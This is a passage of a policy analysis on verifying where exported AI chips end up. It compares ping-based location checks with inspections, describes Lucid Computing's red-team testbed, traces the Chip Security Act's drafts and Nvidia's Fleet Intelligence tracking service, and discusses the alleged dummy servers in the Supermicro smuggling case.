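Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

Avellar and Grunewald, writing for IAPS, agreed with CSET that on-site inspections and pings would be highly effective. But they gave the same rating to their random checks at US embassies and trade offices, which sound close to the mail inspections that CSET rejected. The ratings are judgments by small groups of researchers, and nobody has tried either kind of check on exported AI chips, so the disagreement will probably last until someone does.

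The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios for the two methods that passed, inspections and pings, modeling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

This is a strong result, and it might hold because a landmark can check many chips for almost the same money as a few, while inspectors have to travel to every site. But the ten million scenarios could all be unrealistic if they combine the same few wrong assumptions, and Feldgoise's summary doesn't give the prices or detection rates used in the model.

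The most important assumption is probably how often smugglers defeat the pings. If they could extract keys cheaply and leave convincing stand-ins at every declared address, pings would detect almost nothing, and even an expensive inspection would do better per dollar. No scenario produced that result, so the model presumably gives pings a reasonable chance of working. That may well be right for most smugglers today, but it is an input to the simulation, so the results aren't evidence for it. Inspections can fail too, as the alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case showed.

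The simulation also counts detected chips, not prevented smuggling. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added cost of evasion would deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know how many. After a chip is detected, someone still has to find out where it went, which is why the CSET researchers want inspections as a supplement. Avellar and Grunewald similarly propose running pings continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Inspectors also need to know which chips should be on site. BIS's export records show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it holds today, so a chip registry would help inspections almost as much as it would help pings.

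In its report, CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from Tech Times. That is enough to tell countries apart in most places, but not neighboring data centers, and it doesn't reveal who is using the chip. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* cites CSET's range of 39 to 500 landmarks for the network. At the IAPS price, the smallest network would cost just under $1 million a year.

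R Street, a think tank that opposes rushing to legislate, also describes CSET's comparison of three ways to make a chip sign the challenge. Signing in ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure. Dedicated hardware is the most secure, but it can't help with chips already sold. CSET recommends a compromise, changing the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip itself.

R Street Institute goes too far in objecting that this would open a network path into the TEE and so defeat its purpose. In the IAPS design, the server's CPU handles the network connection and the GPU only signs what the CPU passes to it, much as it already does for attestation. Still, new firmware that processes outside messages could contain mistakes, and a mistake would affect every chip that installed it. An attacker could also stop the checks by flooding the landmarks with traffic. A count of diverted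 chips per dollar leaves out both risks, so the simulation can't be used to judge whether the whole system is worth having.

### Lucid's European testbed

None of these studies tested a working system against people trying to break it. Lucid Computing aims to do that with its European testbed, at a government-funded research institute that Lucid does not name. The institute runs computing clusters for domestic users, and Lucid will fit its equipment to two servers there, each with eight H100s, while they continue to run their normal workloads.

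Lucid plans to verify three claims about these servers. To check where computing runs, it relies on the identity that the control module gives each server. To check how the servers are used, it compares the operator's signed list of jobs with measurements of power and network traffic. A job that draws far more power than its description implies would look suspicious. To check which model is loaded, it uses TEE attestation. A separate machine inside the cluster, the "Assurance Node", cross-checks all these signals and issues a receipt. The system doesn't copy or keep the full network traffic, which matters to an institute with confidential users.

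The host institute directs the red team and writes the test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. Before testing begins, the two sides agree on rules for publishing the results, including failures. This is better than the usual arrangement, in which a company hires its own testers and decides what to release. The red team will try to replace the firmware, forge attestations, falsify the power readings, hide network traffic and physically tamper with the hardware.

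Lucid has set four acceptance targets:

- The estimate of computing work from power use must be within 10% of H100 benchmarks.
- The system must detect an unauthorized change in the GPUs' location.
- It must detect network traffic above approved limits.
- Lucid must fix every vulnerability that the red team finds and that rates as high or critical.

The location target is the vaguest of these because Lucid Computing doesn't specify how far a GPU must move or how soon the system must notice. A system could meet the target without any landmarks by detecting that someone has pulled a GPU out of a monitored server, which is much easier than showing which country the GPU is in afterwards. So even a complete success might reveal little about ping-based location verification over long distances.

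The 10% margin matters more as clusters grow. On 16 GPUs, a 10% error hides the work of fewer than two. If the same error persisted across 100,000 GPUs, an operator could hide the work of 10,000, which is a large cluster in its own right. Random errors would partly cancel out over so many machines, but a consistent bias would not, and a cheater would look for one.

Lucid writes that "sixteen GPUs is not a frontier cluster" and calls the step from two servers to 100,000 chips unsolved. It considers the hardest parts to be the number of devices that have to sit in the path of the network traffic and making sure each one is installed properly. Its design limits and measures side channels, which are unintended leaks of information through timing or power use, for example, but doesn't eliminate them. Lucid also says that the result will not be good enough to verify a treaty.

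The project is due to last 18 months. Lucid's announcement is undated but describes the work as just starting, and no results appear to have been published by early December 2026. If the project began this year, it will end between mid-2027 and mid-2028. So far, the public evidence for Lucid's own system consists of a design and a promise to publish what goes wrong.

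## What lawmakers and chipmakers have done

Congress could decide within weeks whether exporters need a system like Lucid's, though Lucid's testbed may not produce results until 2028. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect the diversion of advanced chips sold abroad. The bill doesn't name a vendor or prescribe a single method, and successive drafts have given the department more freedom to choose the method.

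### What the bill requires

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require "location verification" on every covered chip before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so chipmakers wouldn't have to invent anything, but a technique still in trials on that date might not count.

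According to LegisTrack's summary, companies that hold export licenses have a separate duty to promptly report a chip that turns up away from its licensed location, reaches an unintended user, or has had its security mechanism disabled or spoofed. BIS already relies partly on companies' own disclosures, and the requirement would make them compulsory.

The main requirement has since changed considerably. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to a year, and later versions kept it.

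| Version | Deadline | What the mechanism must do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | 180 days | Implement location verification |
| August 2025, amendment | 1 year | Permit location verification |
| March 2026, committee | 1 year | Reliably show whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as practicable |
| June 2026, amendment | 1 year | The same, as far as recommendations submitted under the bill support it |

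The March version of the bill no longer requires anyone to locate a chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's definition of a security mechanism, which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, counts about four options, any one of which would be enough, and says Commerce would choose among them. The June text (House Rules Committee, 2026) also lets mechanisms vary. The bill could therefore become law and take full effect without anyone setting up a landmark.

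The March requirement also omits the words "before it is exported". A chip registry might therefore enroll chips too late, since an audit at the buyer's site can only happen after export.

If the president signed the one-year version at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until the end of 2027, about six months longer than under the original bill. At the average pace Epoch AI estimated for 2024 and 2025, smugglers would move more than 100,000 chips to China in those extra months. Rehman suspects that industry pressure caused the extension, and points out that Commerce could act before the deadline.

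### From a House bill to the defense bill

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on May 15, 2025, with seven cosponsors from both parties. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is its co-leader in the House, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors the Senate version. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan, as quoted by Transformer, called on the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to keep chips out of countries of concern. This wording did not commit the administration to any action, but the bill's sponsors could cite it as an endorsement.

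In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Neither chamber has passed it as a separate bill, and its supporters have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reported in July on the move to add it to the NDAA with two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips.

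Some conservatives wanted the chip measures left out. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in Townhall in November that they would harm the American chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). But on December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them. His was the last approval they needed to join the package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Two days later Senator Jim Banks said Cotton's measure was "baked into" the Senate's defense bill, IANS reported in *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

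Congress still has to vote on the final package. Faisal describes the package's version of the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the negotiators kept the looser wording of the later drafts.

Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching the Chip Security Act to that bill is a good, though not certain, way to pass it. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to strip another chip measure from that year's bill. If the Chip Security Act is not law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and the committee would have to vote on it again.

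A second attempt would probably start from a strong position. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three measures, is in line to chair the Banking Committee. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican on that committee, expects Warren and several Republicans to keep pushing for the legislation even if President Trump turns other Republicans against it, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

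### Nvidia's tracking service

Nvidia has built its own location service, now called Fleet Intelligence. It announced the software in December 2025 as an option for customers who wanted to monitor their GPUs. The service estimates a chip's location from delays in its communications and from telemetry, the readings a server reports about itself, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin (2026) noted in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the service is free.

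The software will soon be mandatory for some customers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia gave no start date. In Southeast Asia, cloud providers reportedly have to join the monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

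Nvidia's software already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, far more than the 16 in Lucid's planned testbed. But Megaspeed alone imported a number of GPUs comparable to the number the software covers. The new requirement applies to neoclouds, so it leaves out many of the buyers in known smuggling cases, such as universities and shell companies that plan to resell their chips. These buyers have no reason to install the software voluntarily.

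### What is left for Lucid

Nvidia has a large advantage over any outside supplier because only Nvidia can issue its chips' identity keys. Nvidia also writes the firmware, so it can change how a chip responds to a landmark, and it can make tracking a condition of doing business. A company of fifteen people would struggle to charge for location alone when the chipmaker provides it for free.

Lucid also competes with another independent supplier, GeoComply, whose software checks that online gamblers are in places where betting is legal. GeoComply has promoted its technology for export controls in a paper with ASF.

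The best argument for an independent verifier is that Nvidia profits from the sales it would be checking. Faisal reported that Jensen Huang, after his denial in 2025, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. A regulator might well prefer that someone else run the landmarks. An independent verifier could also cover AMD's and Intel's hardware, and Lucid provides evidence about what a chip is running as well as where it is. Still, Lucid's independence would be limited, because it would measure the delay itself but rely on Nvidia's keys to know which Nvidia chip had replied.

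The bill's wording matters to Lucid's business. Nexithon Technologies describes Lucid as betting that regulators will force companies to supply hardware evidence. A ping requirement would help create a market for that evidence, while a rule that accepted audits or a company's own assurances would help much less. It is unclear whether Lucid has met lawmakers, lobbied for the bill, or signed the letter from supporting companies that NBC News reported in June 2026.

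### What inspectors allegedly missed at Supermicro

The Supermicro case is a good test of whether audits can adequately replace pings. In the 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that dummy servers stood in for the diverted machines when inspectors came. The allegations have not been proved in court. If they are true, the inspections failed because a person who counts machines and reads labels can't tell whether the right GPUs are inside.

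Pings would probably have exposed this trick. A dummy server would not have the missing GPUs' keys, so it could not sign a landmark's challenge itself, and relaying the challenge to the GPUs in China would take too long. If the GPUs were switched off, the lack of a response would give BIS a reason to investigate before the next inspection. The accused worked for the company that built the servers, which is a reason to tie the check to the GPU's own key rather than to an identity the server maker supplies.

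This assumes that somebody had enrolled the chips and set a deadline for their first reply. Otherwise, the people involved could have said the servers were still in storage. If they had known about the pings, they might also have tried to extract the keys, but that would have been much harder than setting out dummies.

Inspections could improve too. An inspector could have each GPU sign a fresh number and time the reply on the spot. Rehman also wants visits to be random or at very short notice, since an owner who knows the date can prepare. But the committee's text requires neither measure. Commerce could comply by running periodic audits of the kind that dummy servers allegedly defeated. Nvidia is continuing its own checks at customers' sites after delivery.

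### Feasibility and cost

The chip industry mainly objects that Congress would be mandating something unproven. In July 2025, trade associations including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" requirements. They wanted a full review of feasibility and technical standards first, and warned that the bill could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals", as Transformer reported. Major chip design changes usually take two to three years, while the bill then allowed 180 days. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association still called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

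Nvidia belongs to that association, but its representatives have apparently been more confident in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Its actions support Foster's account, though, since it would hardly require customers to use a location service it considers infeasible.

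The design-cycle argument is also weak for chips that already contain a signing key, because these chips need new software or firmware, not new silicon. IAPS thought the work could take as little as six months. The bill's sponsors have doubled the time allowed. The landmarks would cost little compared with the chips.

It is fairer to call location verification untested than infeasible. No red-team trial has been published, but that is a weak reason to avoid collecting location evidence, because a wrong reading does limited damage if it only prompts an inquiry.

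### Backdoors and foreign trust

In 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia publicly stated that they contained no "kill switches" or backdoors and argued that both were bad ideas. Transformer linked the Chinese questions to the tracking legislation. A foreign buyer may see little difference between a chip that reports to a server at Washington's request and one that Washington can control. If enough buyers thought this way and turned to Huawei, the United States would lose both the sales and its knowledge of where the computing power is.

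Ping-based location verification does not need a kill switch or a backdoor. The landmark receives the chip's identity and measures the delay, but gets no information about the data the chip is processing. This defense is weaker for Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which also uses telemetry. A customer who distrusts Nvidia could reasonably ask what else the software collects.

Buyers may also benefit from tracking. The Senate bill includes a finding that security mechanisms may allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. The finding doesn't oblige the Commerce Department to relax anything, but a buyer in Malaysia might accept tracking if it meant getting chips sooner. Nvidia now seems willing to assume that its foreign cloud customers will tolerate it.

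Beijing also objects to the wider package, and in July 2026 it denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains. Its opposition is a poor argument against checks meant to keep restricted chips out of China, but Chinese retaliation could threaten Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips there. Those sales brought in $2.4 billion last quarter, according to Faisal, although Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

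### Remote users

Location checks also don't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Cotton, the bill's Senate sponsor, has warned that China obtains advanced computing through "both smuggling and remote access". Better location checks might lead some buyers to rent chips instead of smuggling them.

This objection is correct, but it calls for a second rule and doesn't make the first useless. Commerce has issued new rules on remote access that affect Malaysia and Singapore, and Nvidia is applying them worldwide. Nvidia also supports legislation to give those rules a firmer legal basis, and the AI Overwatch Act would address such rentals. Location evidence would still help enforce these rules, because a regulator can question a cloud company about its customers only if the chips are still there. Lucid's records of what a machine runs might help with the rest, although they don't by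 themselves identify who ordered the work.

### If Washington loosens the controls

In 2025 the most serious doubt was whether the US government would still want to keep chips from China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if that desire exists, and that it "may not exist for much longer". The administration had begun to relax controls on some Nvidia chips. Nobody needs to smuggle chips that China can buy legally, so a looser policy would reduce the need for tracking.

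That prospect looks more distant now. Washington still allows H200 sales to China case by case, but Nvidia has stopped making them, and Congress is close to writing the ban on Blackwell-class chips into law. The ban would last at least 18 months and Commerce would have up to a year to set its tracking rules, so the two might overlap for as little as six months. After that, the rules would have little to enforce unless Congress or the administration kept the newest chips restricted.
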